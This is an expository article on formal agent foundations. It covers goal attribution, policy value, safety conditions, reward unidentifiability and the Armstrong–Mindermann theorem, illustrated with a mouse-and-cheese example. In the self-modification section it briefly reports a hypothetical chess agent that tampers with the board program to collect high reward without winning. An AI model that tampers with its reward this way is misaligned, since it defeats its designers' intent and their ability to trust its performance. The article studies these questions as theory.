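# Formal questions about agents: having a goal, being better than another agent, and being able to violate a condition

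## The three questions and the formal setting

Agent foundations is a theoretical field, close to decision theory and mathematical logic, that studies what it means for a system to be an agent. In this literature, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as an animal, a chess program or, on generous readings, even a thermostat. Three questions about agents keep coming up: whether an agent has a given goal, whether it is better than another agent, and whether it can ever violate a stated condition, such as keeping its goal when it changes its own code.

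People say things like "the dog wants to go out", "she is a stronger chess player than he is" and "the lift never moves with its doors open" without defining their terms. The lack of definitions becomes a problem with agents that can alter themselves. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an agent made of the same kind of parts as the world around it and therefore able to rework those parts. They ask how such an agent could be sure that its improvements will preserve its original goals, and how an agent could build a more intelligent successor that still works towards the first agent's goals. Any proof that a goal survives such a change requires a definition of what it means to have the goal. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, wants that definition for a more practical reason. People increasingly predict AI systems by talking about what the systems are trying to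 do, while others object that software cannot have goals. He thinks the objection should be answered with definitions precise enough to measure a system's goals and beliefs, or the lack of them.

### Histories, policies and value

The usual setting comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns an observation $e_t$, which may include a numerical reward. A *history* is the record so far, $h_t = a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_te_t$.

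A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for every history $h$, the probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ of each possible next action. An *environment* $\mu$ is the matching rule for the other side: for every history and action it gives the probability $\mu(e \mid ha)$ of each next observation. Together they fix how likely every history is:

$$P(h_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{k-1})\,\mu(e_k \mid h_{k-1}a_k).$$

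In some papers, including *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), the policy picks one action with certainty, which is the special case where every probability is 0 or 1.

A policy in this sense covers every possible history, including those that never happen, so it already includes everything the agent would do after learning something. Learning by itself is therefore not self-modification. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that a standard learning algorithm such as Q-learning follows a single policy throughout, even though its preferred action in a given situation changes with experience.

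A *utility function* $u$ represents a goal by assigning a number to each history, often between 0 and 1. For an agent that cares only about reward, $u(h_t)$ equals the last reward. Writing a goal this way requires choosing a number even for outcomes that ordinary language leaves unclear. For example, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether wanting cheese tomorrow still counts as wanting cheese, and whether wanting cheese only with olives does.

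The *value* of a policy is the total utility that it can expect, with later utility counting for less:

$$V_u^{\pi,\mu} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} u(h_t)\right], \qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over histories with the probabilities above, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, one unit of utility counts 1 at the first step, 0.9 at the next and 0.81 after that. An agent that collects 1 at every step forever has value $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, and everything after step 44 contributes less than a hundredth of it. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite, at the price of near-indifference to the far future. The same quantity also makes sense from the middle of a history onwards:

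$$V_u^{\pi,\mu}(h) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\sum_e \mu(e \mid ha)\left[u(hae) + \gamma V_u^{\pi,\mu}(hae)\right].$$

In words: take the utility of the next step, add the discounted value of whatever situation results, and average.

This setting separates the agent from its environment, with a well-defined channel between them. Demski and Garrabrant call such models "dualistic" and stress how much they leave out. A real agent is smaller than its world and has no guaranteed boundary, and the world may contain copies of it. The definitions below still rely on the dualistic idealisation.

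### A mouse and a piece of cheese

One small world is enough to try the definitions on. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, place a mouse at the centre of a short corridor. A block of cheese lies to its left or its right with equal probability, the mouse observes which, and it moves one step. If it moves towards the cheese it gets the cheese. The policy of interest moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and the utility function gives $+1$ for obtaining the cheese and $-1$ otherwise. Four things can happen:

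| Cheese | Move | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.4 | +1 |
| left | right | 0.1 | −1 |
| right | right | 0.4 | +1 |
| right | left | 0.1 | −1 |

There is only one move, so discounting has no effect, and the value is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has value 1, and one that tosses a coin has value 0.

### The questions in form

**Having a goal** is a relation between a policy and a utility function. Under the simplest definition, $\pi$ has the goal $u$ when no other policy reaches a higher value. The mouse above then does not have the goal of getting cheese, since 0.6 is less than 1. This seems too strict, because the mouse finds the cheese four times out of five. One remedy is to give each pair $(\pi, u)$ a number for the degree to which $\pi$ has the goal $u$, instead of a yes or no.

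The relation also involves the environment the agent takes itself to be in, which is easy to overlook. In Levine's example, a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic may have a friendly goal but a wrong map. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) account for this by defining the goal and the environment they attribute to an agent as a single object. The attributed environment need not be the real one.

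**Being better** is an ordering of policies. For a single utility function in a single environment, policies can be ordered by their value. Changing the utility function can reverse the ordering. If utility measures cheese, the cheese-seeking mouse scores 0.6 and a mouse that always turns left scores 0. If utility is instead $+1$ for ending up on the left and $-1$ for ending up on the right, the cheese-seeker scores 0, because it ends up on each side half the time, and the left-turner scores 1. Ordering agents without fixing a goal or environment requires a rule for combining many such comparisons. One such rule is the Legg-Hutter score, which averages reward over all computable environments.

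**Being able to violate a condition** concerns every history that a policy can produce. Leike and Hutter call a history *consistent* with a policy when each action in it is the one the policy selects; for a policy with probabilities, the natural reading is that each action had a probability above zero. Let $B$ be the set of histories that break the condition. The policy can never violate the condition if

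$$\text{for every history } h \text{ consistent with } \pi:\quad h \notin B.$$

Anyone making this claim must also specify whether the observations come from a known environment or could come from any environment. For example, the mouse can violate the condition "never move away from the cheese", as two rows of the table show. A mouse that errs once in a billion moves can violate it too, because the claim is about whether a violation is possible, however unlikely.

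This form suits a *safety condition*, which is a condition whose violation is always evident after finitely many steps. An example is "never move away from the cheese." "Sooner or later reach the cheese" is not a safety condition, because after any finite number of steps without reaching it, the mouse might still get there.

### The intentional stance

None of these definitions settles when it is reasonable to say that something has a goal. Much of the literature starts from the answer of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance means predicting from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature, and the design stance means predicting from how its parts are supposed to function. The *intentional stance* means predicting what it will do by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and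 desires (Dennett, quoted in Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018, *Agents and Devices*).

Taking the intentional stance towards an object means predicting its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object for which this is useful counts as an intentional system, whether or not it really has beliefs. Orseau and colleagues compare goal-based and mechanical descriptions in three cases. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For the neural network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo, a mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary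 numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

McGregor and colleagues add that the stance is an option for an observer, not a property of the system. They also say that several combinations of goal and belief may fit the same behaviour, so an observer who takes the stance can still choose among them. They count this as a strength of their approach, though it is a drawback for anyone who hopes to identify *the* goal of a system.

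### Description length

The thermostat and AlphaGo examples depend on how long a description is, and Kolmogorov complexity is a standard way to make that exact. The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$ on a fixed universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A record of a million coin tosses usually can't be produced by a program much shorter than the record itself.

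A prior is a set of weights that a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing evidence. In the *Solomonoff prior*, the hypotheses are computable rules for what comes next, and a rule whose program is $\ell$ bits long gets weight $2^{-\ell}$. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit rule has a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit rule about one in a million. The hypotheses can be environments, as in Leike and Hutter's work, or possible descriptions of an observed system, as in Orseau and colleagues' work.

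Both notions depend on the choice of machine. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another, just as a sentence may be short in one language and clumsy in the next. The dependence has a limit, which the *invariance theorem* states: for two universal machines $U$ and $U'$ there is a constant $c$, the same for every $x$, with

$$|K_U(x) - K_{U'}(x)| \le c.$$

This is because a fixed translator lets either machine run the other's programs, and $c$ is roughly the translator's length. A fixed constant hardly matters for very long objects, but it can determine the order of short ones. If one description of a mouse takes 12 bits and its rival takes 15, a constant of 100 allows another machine to reverse their order, and 100 bits amount to a factor of $2^{100}$ in the prior. The theorem also doesn't determine which machine to use. Leike and Hutter construct one with no programs below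 a chosen length, concede that it is unnatural, and report that the search for a natural choice has no answer in sight.

### Behaviour and structure

A policy completely describes a system's behaviour. McGregor and colleagues imagine a theorist who knows a system's whole policy, and so knows how it would respond to any inputs over any number of trials, but who may still know nothing about what the system contains.

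Two mice might both always go to the cheese, but by different mechanisms. One stores a number for each outcome, calculates the expected utility of moving left and of moving right, and picks the move with the higher value. The other has a reflex that turns it towards the smell. Their policies are identical, so any definition of a goal in terms of policies must attribute a goal to both or to neither. A definition in terms of structure can distinguish them, provided that somebody can look inside and recognise a goal there. Rajcic and Søgaard describe current research as divided in this way between behavioural and mechanistic approaches. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) develops a structural version of Dennett's idea. It proposes replacing his comparison of predictions with a check on whether the system's internal dynamics are consistent with its having beliefs about hidden facts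 and acting optimally on them.

### Two meanings of "the goal is preserved"

The difference between behaviour and structure matters most when an agent can change itself. Everitt and colleagues model self-modification by giving each action two parts. One part acts on the world, and the other selects either the policy or the utility function that the agent will use at the next step. If $u_1$ is the original utility function and $u_t$ is the one in place at step $t$, "the goal is preserved" can mean either that $u_t = u_1$ at every step or that later behaviour still does well by $u_1$, whatever the agent now stores. Everitt and colleagues use the second, behavioural standard. They measure an agent's performance by the expected discounted $u_1$-utility of its future behaviour, taking into account any modifications it makes to itself.

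An agent's stored function and its behaviour can change independently. Suppose that the mouse keeps its stored numbers, $+1$ for cheese and $-1$ for none, but installs the policy of always turning left. The value by that stored function falls from 0.6 to 0. An accident can have the same effect; Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. If the mouse instead overwrites its numbers with $+2$ and 0, the new function ranks all policies exactly as before, so the mouse's behaviour need not change.

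An agent that keeps its utility function and scores well by it may still not do what its designer had in mind. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent whose utility is the reward it receives. If the agent uses a bug to replace its utility function with the constant 1, it has plainly dropped its goal. If it instead tampers with the chessboard program to get high rewards without winning, its utility function is unchanged and it scores very well by that function, but it has stopped trying to win at chess. Demski and Garrabrant describe a related failure, the *ontological crisis*, in which an agent discovers that its goal was framed in terms that do not match the real world, so even an unchanged utility function no longer clearly specifies what to aim for.

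For the mouse with the reflex, the stored-function meaning has nothing to apply to. Somebody must first attribute a goal to it from its behaviour, and since any behaviour at all fits some goal, a careless attribution can make the claim of preservation empty. Once $u_1$ is settled, one way to write the behavioural meaning, for an agent that starts with policy $\pi_1$ and after history $h$ runs policy $\pi_t$, is

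$$\text{for every history } h \text{ consistent with } \pi_1 \text{ and its modifications:}\quad V_{u_1}^{\pi_t,\mu}(h) \ge V_{u_1}^{\pi_1,\mu}(h).$$

Using $u_1$ in this line assumes that we can say which goal the agent had. The inequality compares the policy now running with the one it replaced. The phrase "for every history" makes the line a claim that a certain kind of change can never happen.

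## Why behaviour alone does not determine a goal

Under the simplest definition, an agent has a goal if no other policy reaches a higher value than its own. This looked too strict for the mouse, but it is also far too lenient, because every policy meets it for some utility function.

### Every policy maximises something

Take any policy $\pi$ that picks one definite action after each history, and build a utility function from its choices:

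$$u(h,a) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ picks } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The policy $\pi$ receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so no other policy can have a higher value, and $\pi$ is optimal. The construction uses only the policy itself, so it works equally well for a chess champion and for a machine that spins in circles.

The construction needs a small change when a run can end early. Suppose that $\pi$ immediately steps left over a ledge, but would walk safely forever after a first step to the right. Stepping left earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. With $\gamma = 0.9$, stepping right earns 0 at first and then $0.9 + 0.81 + \ldots = 9$, so $\pi$ is no longer optimal. Giving a reward of 0 on every step from the first departure from $\pi$ onward fixes this.

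When a policy chooses between moves at random, its value is the weighted average of the moves' values, so a mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 can be optimal only if both of its moves are worth the same. By the simplest definition, the mouse can therefore have only goals for which its move makes no difference.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) to dispute the claim that a very intelligent AI system must pursue goals. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms chooses as if it maximised the expectation of some utility function. According to related arguments, an agent that departs from this pattern follows a strategy that some other strategy beats. Some people conclude from these results that a very intelligent AI system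 must be a maximiser, and therefore must pursue goals. Shah accepts that it must be a maximiser but calls this a "vacuous constraint", since a robot that constantly twitches also maximises some utility function, as does an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with the letter A. So does a trader who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry and a third to get the apple back, if the utility function assigns the highest value to histories with exactly those swaps.

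Shah agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot on purpose, and he expects an agent with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time. He denies only that intelligence implies a goal without facts about how people build agents. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts that the argument is technically sound and that every object maximises some utility function, but argues that modelling an object that way is only sometimes a good idea. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disputes Shah's conclusion. Another response, which MacDermott and colleagues adopt, is to allow only utility functions of chosen variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese.

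### Reward functions with the same optimal policies

Behaviour can also leave a goal ambiguous when the candidates are ordinary reward functions rather than contrived utility functions, though the ambiguity is milder. This happens in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, an environment in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Each step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ has a reward $R(s,a,s')$. Researchers normally assume they know how the agent plans, for instance that it acts optimally.

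Adding a constant to every reward changes no choice in a run that never ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an extra 1 per step adds 10 to the value of every policy alike. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number only changes the unit. The third change is harder to spot. *Potential-based shaping* takes any function $\Phi$ that gives a number to each state, and sets

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

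Along any path, the added terms include the potential of each state after the first twice, with a plus sign on arrival and a minus sign one step later, at the same discount. These cancel, leaving only the starting term $-\Phi(s_0)$. That term is the same for every policy, so the optimal policies do not change.

A mouse starts two steps from its cheese, and $R_1$ gives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for anything else. Suppose the middle square has a potential of 0.5, the other squares have 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The first step forward then gives $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, and the second gives $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The discounted total is $0.45 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, the same as under $R_1$. The mouse gains nothing by stepping forward and back, since that gives $0.45 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0$. An observer who sees it walk straight to the cheese can't tell whether it values getting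 nearer to the cheese or only reaching it.

Ng and co-authors proved in 1999 that shaping preserves optimal policies in every Markov decision process. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much ambiguity about the reward remains for many kinds of data. A policy that takes every optimal action with positive probability determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal in every state. Shaping is one such change, and making every suboptimal action a thousand times worse is another, because an agent that never takes those actions gives no evidence of how bad they are.

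A noisy agent reveals more about its goal, because how often it errs depends on how strongly it prefers one action to another. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta A}$, where $A$ is the action's advantage (its value minus that of the best action) and $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. For the mouse, getting the cheese is worth 2 more than missing it, so the odds of 0.8 to 0.2 give $e^{2\beta} = 4$ and $\beta = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. An observer who already knows $\beta$ can recover the difference of 2 from the odds. If a mouse with the same $\beta$ went to the cheese 99 times in 100, the difference would have to be more than three times as large. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to shaping and $S'$-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results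 of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same.

### What other environments reveal

Redistributing reward among the possible outcomes of an action, while keeping its expected value the same, is harmless until the environment changes. Suppose that a lever gives a mouse cheese half the time and grain half the time. Rewards of 1 for each have an expected value of 1, and so do rewards of $-8$ for cheese and 10 for grain, so both explain the same lever-pressing. In a new box where the lever always gives cheese, the expected reward is 1 under the first reward function and $-8$ under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. For any choice of expected rewards wherever the transition probabilities of two environments differ, some reward function has those values in the second environment and still fits the first perfectly. The result depends on letting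 rewards vary with the state that follows an action.

Watching an agent in several environments can narrow down its reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a psychologist who designs several mazes and watches one mouse in all of them. They call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent when they produce the same optimal policies in every possible environment. With rewards attached to states, this happens exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. For example, rewards of $(1,2,3,4)$ and $(0,\tfrac13,\tfrac23,1)$ for four states are equivalent. No experiment can distinguish equivalent reward functions, and Amin and Singh see no reason to want to. If the experimenter may choose any transition probabilities, a small, logarithmic number of experiments removes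 all other ambiguity about an optimal agent's reward function.

The one exception is that no number of experiments can rule out a constant reward. An agent with a constant reward cares about nothing, so it may do anything, including exactly what an agent that wants cheese would do.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, obtain a similar result for agents that receive a bonus, with weight $\lambda$, for keeping their choices random. Write $T(s' \mid s,a)$ for the transition probabilities. For any function $v$ of the states, the reward

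$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

makes the observed policy $\pi$ optimal and gives it the value function $v$. So the policy alone carries no information about how good the agent takes each state to be. A count of unknowns shows the size of the gap. With 10 states and 2 actions there are 20 rewards to find, but the two probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only 10 independent numbers. The other 10 stay free.

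Cao and colleagues can recover the reward up to a constant if they also observe behaviour under the same reward with a second discount factor or in a sufficiently different environment, which supplies the missing equations. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for two discount factors to be enough. It also shows that the reward cannot be recovered this way when the environment contains a variable that the agent's actions do not influence. For example, if nothing a mouse does affects the weather, its choices cannot reveal whether it likes sunshine.

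These papers succeed partly because of where they attach the reward. Amin and Singh attach rewards to states, and Cao and colleagues attach them to states and actions. In both cases, a shaped reward that fits one maze generally fails in the next. If rewards could be attached to the step between two states, new mazes alone would never reveal shaping, because with a fixed discount factor it preserves optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are.

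### When the planner is unknown too

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. For people and mice, nobody does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption. They describe an agent by a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and the planner $p$ maps reward functions to policies. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, along with its biases and its incompetence. A pair is *compatible* with the policy $\pi$ when

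$$p(R) = \pi.$$

They then give the observer every advantage: perfect knowledge of the environment and of the whole policy, so that further watching can teach nothing.

By their no-free-lunch theorem, for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$ there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function. Any reward function is therefore compatible with any behaviour. Observing behaviour in more environments does not help, because a planner can also return the complete pattern of behaviour across all of them.

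The mouse example shows that behaviour can leave the goal undetermined even when the planner is less absurd than the theorem's. The last two columns add a keeper who has watched the mouse and now decides whether it gets cheese.

| Reading of the mouse | Planner | Reward with / without cheese | Chance of moving to the cheese | Reward if the keeper always gives cheese | Reward if the keeper never does |
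|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| likes cheese, sometimes errs | better move with probability 0.8 | +1 / −1 | 0.8 | +1 | −1 |
| dislikes cheese, usually errs | worse move with probability 0.8 | −1 / +1 | 0.8 | −1 | +1 |
| has a habit and no preference | the same 0.8 policy for any reward | 0 / 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows describe Boltzmann models, one with $\beta = 0.69$ and a reward function, the other with $\beta = -0.69$ and the negative of that function. Both give the same probabilities for the mouse's actions, so watching it for longer would not distinguish them.

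Opposite goals can explain the same action even if we don't assume that the agent reliably picks the worse option. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens can beat. She calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confident play, that he does have them. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand. Alice is rational in both cases but estimates Bob's hand differently.

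Choosing the wrong pair can be costly. The *regret* of a policy under a reward function is the gap between the best achievable value and the value that the policy achieves. A keeper who always gives cheese to a mouse that hates it has a regret of $1 - (-1) = 2$, the largest possible here. Tossing a coin is the cautious choice, and its regret is 1 whether the mouse likes cheese or hates it. No policy does better in the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general statement from a 2017 paper by Everitt and co-authors on corrupted reward signals:

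$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_{\pi',R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R).$$

For any policy, some reward function makes the agent's regret at least half of the worst regret that any policy could have. This is because $R$ and $-R$ are both possible reward functions. Whatever a policy gains under one it loses under the other, so its two regrets add up to at least the worst possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the regret as near-maximal in their introduction, but the bound they state guarantees only half.

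### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Results of this kind usually disappear once an observer prefers simple hypotheses, and the obvious objection to the table is that its second and third rows are needlessly odd. The main contribution of Armstrong and Mindermann is to show that simplicity, measured by Kolmogorov complexity, does not remove the odd readings. They consider these three degenerate pairs:

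- $(p_\pi, 0)$: a planner that always returns $\pi$, with a reward of zero everywhere.
- $(p_g, R_\pi)$: a greedy planner that takes whatever action pays most at once, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 otherwise.
- $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$: a planner that takes whatever pays least at once, with the negative of that reward.

The reward $R_\pi$ is again Shah's construction. The proofs cover policies that always choose the same action in a given state. They also cover the mouse if its state includes the roll of a ten-sided die, where 1 to 8 sends it towards the cheese and 9 or 10 sends it away. Under the second pair, the mouse then never errs, because it wants the cheese on a roll of 1 to 8 and wants to avoid it on a roll of 9 or 10.

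The argument for their simplicity has two steps. Any compatible pair yields the policy when one applies its planner to its reward, so a program for the pair becomes a program for $\pi$ with a few extra bits:

$$K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + c_1 .$$

In the other direction, a few lines of code turn a program for $\pi$ into any of the degenerate pairs, so that, for example,

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c_2 .$$

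Together these make the degenerate pairs at most $c_1 + c_2$ bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair. The constants are small in any language that can express such operations briefly, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann mean by a reasonable language. They concede that one could design a language that encodes the sensible pair as the single symbol 0 and makes every other pair very long.

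Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the pair people would endorse for a human being is much more complex than this minimum, because it would have to include every bias and its exact size. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what counts as irrational also vary between cultures and within one person over time, so any particular judgement contains information that the behaviour does not. They label this part of the argument a conjecture. It seems plausible for humans but doubtful for the mouse, since "likes cheese, errs one time in five" is about as short as a description of the mouse's habit.

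Reversing the sign needs no conjecture. If $(p,R)$ is compatible, so is $(-p,-R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that treats each reward function as its negative. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the pair's complexity. Under the Solomonoff prior, two pairs of comparable complexity can still have very unequal weights, but nothing guarantees that the difference favours the true pair. A program that searches for the worst action is no longer than one that searches for the best.

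Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help either. If the measure counts running time, $(p_\pi,0)$ is still as simple as the policy itself. Penalising only complex rewards favours the same pair, and penalising only complex planners favours the pair with the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but someone can then explain half of the states with one degenerate pair and half with another. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, replies that complexity bounds can single out goals.

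### Which assumptions help, and when a unique goal matters

People often agree about what others want. Since the theorem applies to them too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. These *normative assumptions* are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Two would settle the mouse's case. "It chooses the better option more often than the worse" rules out the explanation that it dislikes cheese, and "it has some preference about cheese" rules out the explanation that it acts from habit. Neither assumption follows from the 0.8. Asking an agent that can talk does not solve the problem, because its answer is another action that the planner has to account for.

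Such assumptions can matter a great deal in practice. Suppose a manipulative advertisement gets someone to buy a product. An observer who assumes that people are always rational concludes that the buyer wanted it. An observer who assumes that manipulation stops people from acting rationally concludes that the buyer's wishes never changed and that the purchase went against them. Both accounts predict the same purchase and differ only on whether the advertiser helped the buyer.

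The standard results on inverse reinforcement learning also depend on strong normative assumptions, such as optimality or Boltzmann rationality with a known positive $\beta$. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations rarely fit either assumption perfectly, so the learning algorithms are often based on a wrong model of how their data were produced. Their theorems establish what an observer could learn if the assumed planner were the true one.

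For many purposes this ambiguity doesn't matter. All compatible pairs predict the same behaviour by definition, and someone who knows the whole policy can predict behaviour without knowing the goal. Someone who wants a reward function only to compute an optimal policy in the same environment can use any function with the same optimal policies. But Cao and colleagues point out that predicting what agents will do in changed conditions may require knowing their actual reward function. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules shift when government policy changes, so a pattern fitted to past behaviour can fail when a government acts on it.

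Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One searches for the best move, and the other looks up the same moves in a giant table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, while the table program loses to almost anyone. Strictly, the programs are two different policies, since they act differently in histories where the rules change. An observer who has seen only ordinary games has seen only behaviour that the two share, so saying that either program "is trying to win" is a guess about how it would act if the rules changed.

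The three readings of the mouse also imply different behaviour if its planning improves. Given more time to choose, a mouse that likes cheese should reach it more than 80% of the time, one that dislikes cheese should start to avoid it, and one with a habit should carry on as before. An observer can use this experiment to decide between the readings only by assuming that extra time makes a mouse choose better, which is an assumption about the planner.

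## Goals as the shorter explanation of behaviour

A preference for short descriptions may settle whether describing a system by a goal is shorter than describing it mechanically, but it does not reveal which goal an agent has. Two definitions make that comparison exact. Orseau and colleagues calculate the probability that a system is an agent, given its behaviour. Kosoy counts how many bits of a policy's complexity a goal can account for.

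Oesterheld had already combined the intentional stance with Bayes' theorem in 2016, for patterns in cellular automata (grids of cells that change by fixed local rules). He did so without a specific model of how agents behave, as MacDermott and colleagues note, whereas Orseau and colleagues supply one.

### Agents and devices

In this approach, a *device* is a policy that the observer writes down directly, as a rule that gives the probabilities of a system's next action from its history. An *agent* also has a policy, but the observer derives it from a utility function by working out which actions would serve that function. Any system can be described in both ways, so the two descriptions can be compared by how well they predict the same actions.

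The observer does not know in advance which device or which goal to try, and therefore averages over many of each:

$$M_d = \sum_d w_d\, P(a_{1:T} \mid d), \qquad M_g = \sum_u w_u\, P(a_{1:T} \mid u).$$

Here $a_{1:T}$ are the $T$ observed actions, and each set of weights adds up to 1. All probabilities take the system's observations as given. With a prior probability of one half for each kind of description, Bayes' rule gives

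$$P(\text{agent} \mid a_{1:T}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}.$$

Economy matters because an observer who spreads the weights over many hypotheses leaves little for the one that turns out to be right.

One bad move would refute the hypothesis of a perfect agent, so Orseau and colleagues assume *$\epsilon$-greedy* agents, which choose a best action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other action with probability $\epsilon$. The observer doesn't know $\epsilon$ either, and gives equal weight to every value from 0 to 1. Suppose that there are $n$ possible actions, that exactly one is best at each step, and that the system chose the best one $T^+$ times out of $T$. The average over $\epsilon$ then has a simple form:

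$$P(a_{1:T} \mid u) = \left(\frac{1}{n-1}\right)^{T-T^+} \frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{T^+}^{-1}.$$

The first factor accounts for the $n-1$ wrong actions available to an agent that errs. If several actions are equally good, the formula divides the probability among them.

The devices in their experiments react to a *context*, which consists of what is in front of the system and which way it last moved. Within each context, the observer gives equal weight to every way of dividing probability among the $n$ actions. If the system visited context $c$ a total of $T_c$ times and took action $i$ there $T_{c,i}$ times, the context contributes

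$$\frac{(n-1)!\,\prod_i T_{c,i}!}{(T_c+n-1)!},$$

and $M_d$ is the product of these numbers over all contexts.

### Ten moves in one direction

Suppose a system that can move in four directions moves right ten times through empty cells, and the context is the same each time. The device likelihood is

$$M_d = \frac{3!\,10!}{13!} = \frac{6}{1716} \approx 0.0035.$$

Predicting one move at a time gives the same number. The device description gives the first move to the right a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6 and the tenth 10/13, and the product of all ten probabilities is 6/1716.

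Now suppose there are four possible goals, and every move is the only best move for one of them and a mistake for the rest. The fitting goal gives the moves a probability of 1/11, and the others add almost nothing, so

$$M_g \approx \tfrac14 \times \tfrac1{11} \approx 0.023, \qquad P(\text{agent}) \approx \frac{0.023}{0.023+0.0035} \approx 0.87.$$

The agent description has to spread its weight over four goals, but fitting it takes fewer observations because the only number to estimate is the error rate. Fitting the device description requires estimating how the system divides its moves among four directions.

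If moving right is never the best move for any of the goals, all ten moves count as errors under every goal. The agent likelihood falls to $(1/3)^{10}/11$, or about 0.0000015, and the probability that the system is an agent falls to about 0.0004. The system's behaviour is the same in both cases, and only the positions of the goals differ.

The observer's assumptions matter about as much:

| Case | Probability of an agent |
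|---|---|
| One of four goals fits | 0.87 |
| No goal fits | 0.0004 |
| One of 1,000 goals fits | 0.025 |
| One of four goals fits, but the prior for agents is 1 in 100 | 0.06 |

The formulas also apply to the mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. Suppose that in ten runs the cheese is on each side five times, and the mouse finds it four times out of five on each side. With two actions and two contexts, the device likelihood is $(1/30)^2 = 1/900$. The goal of getting cheese has a likelihood of $1/(11 \times 45) = 1/495$, so the probability that the mouse is an agent is 0.65. But the goal of avoiding cheese also has a likelihood of 1/495, because there are as many ways to choose eight runs out of ten as to choose two. The calculation therefore favours an agent but doesn't show whether its goal is to get cheese or to avoid it.

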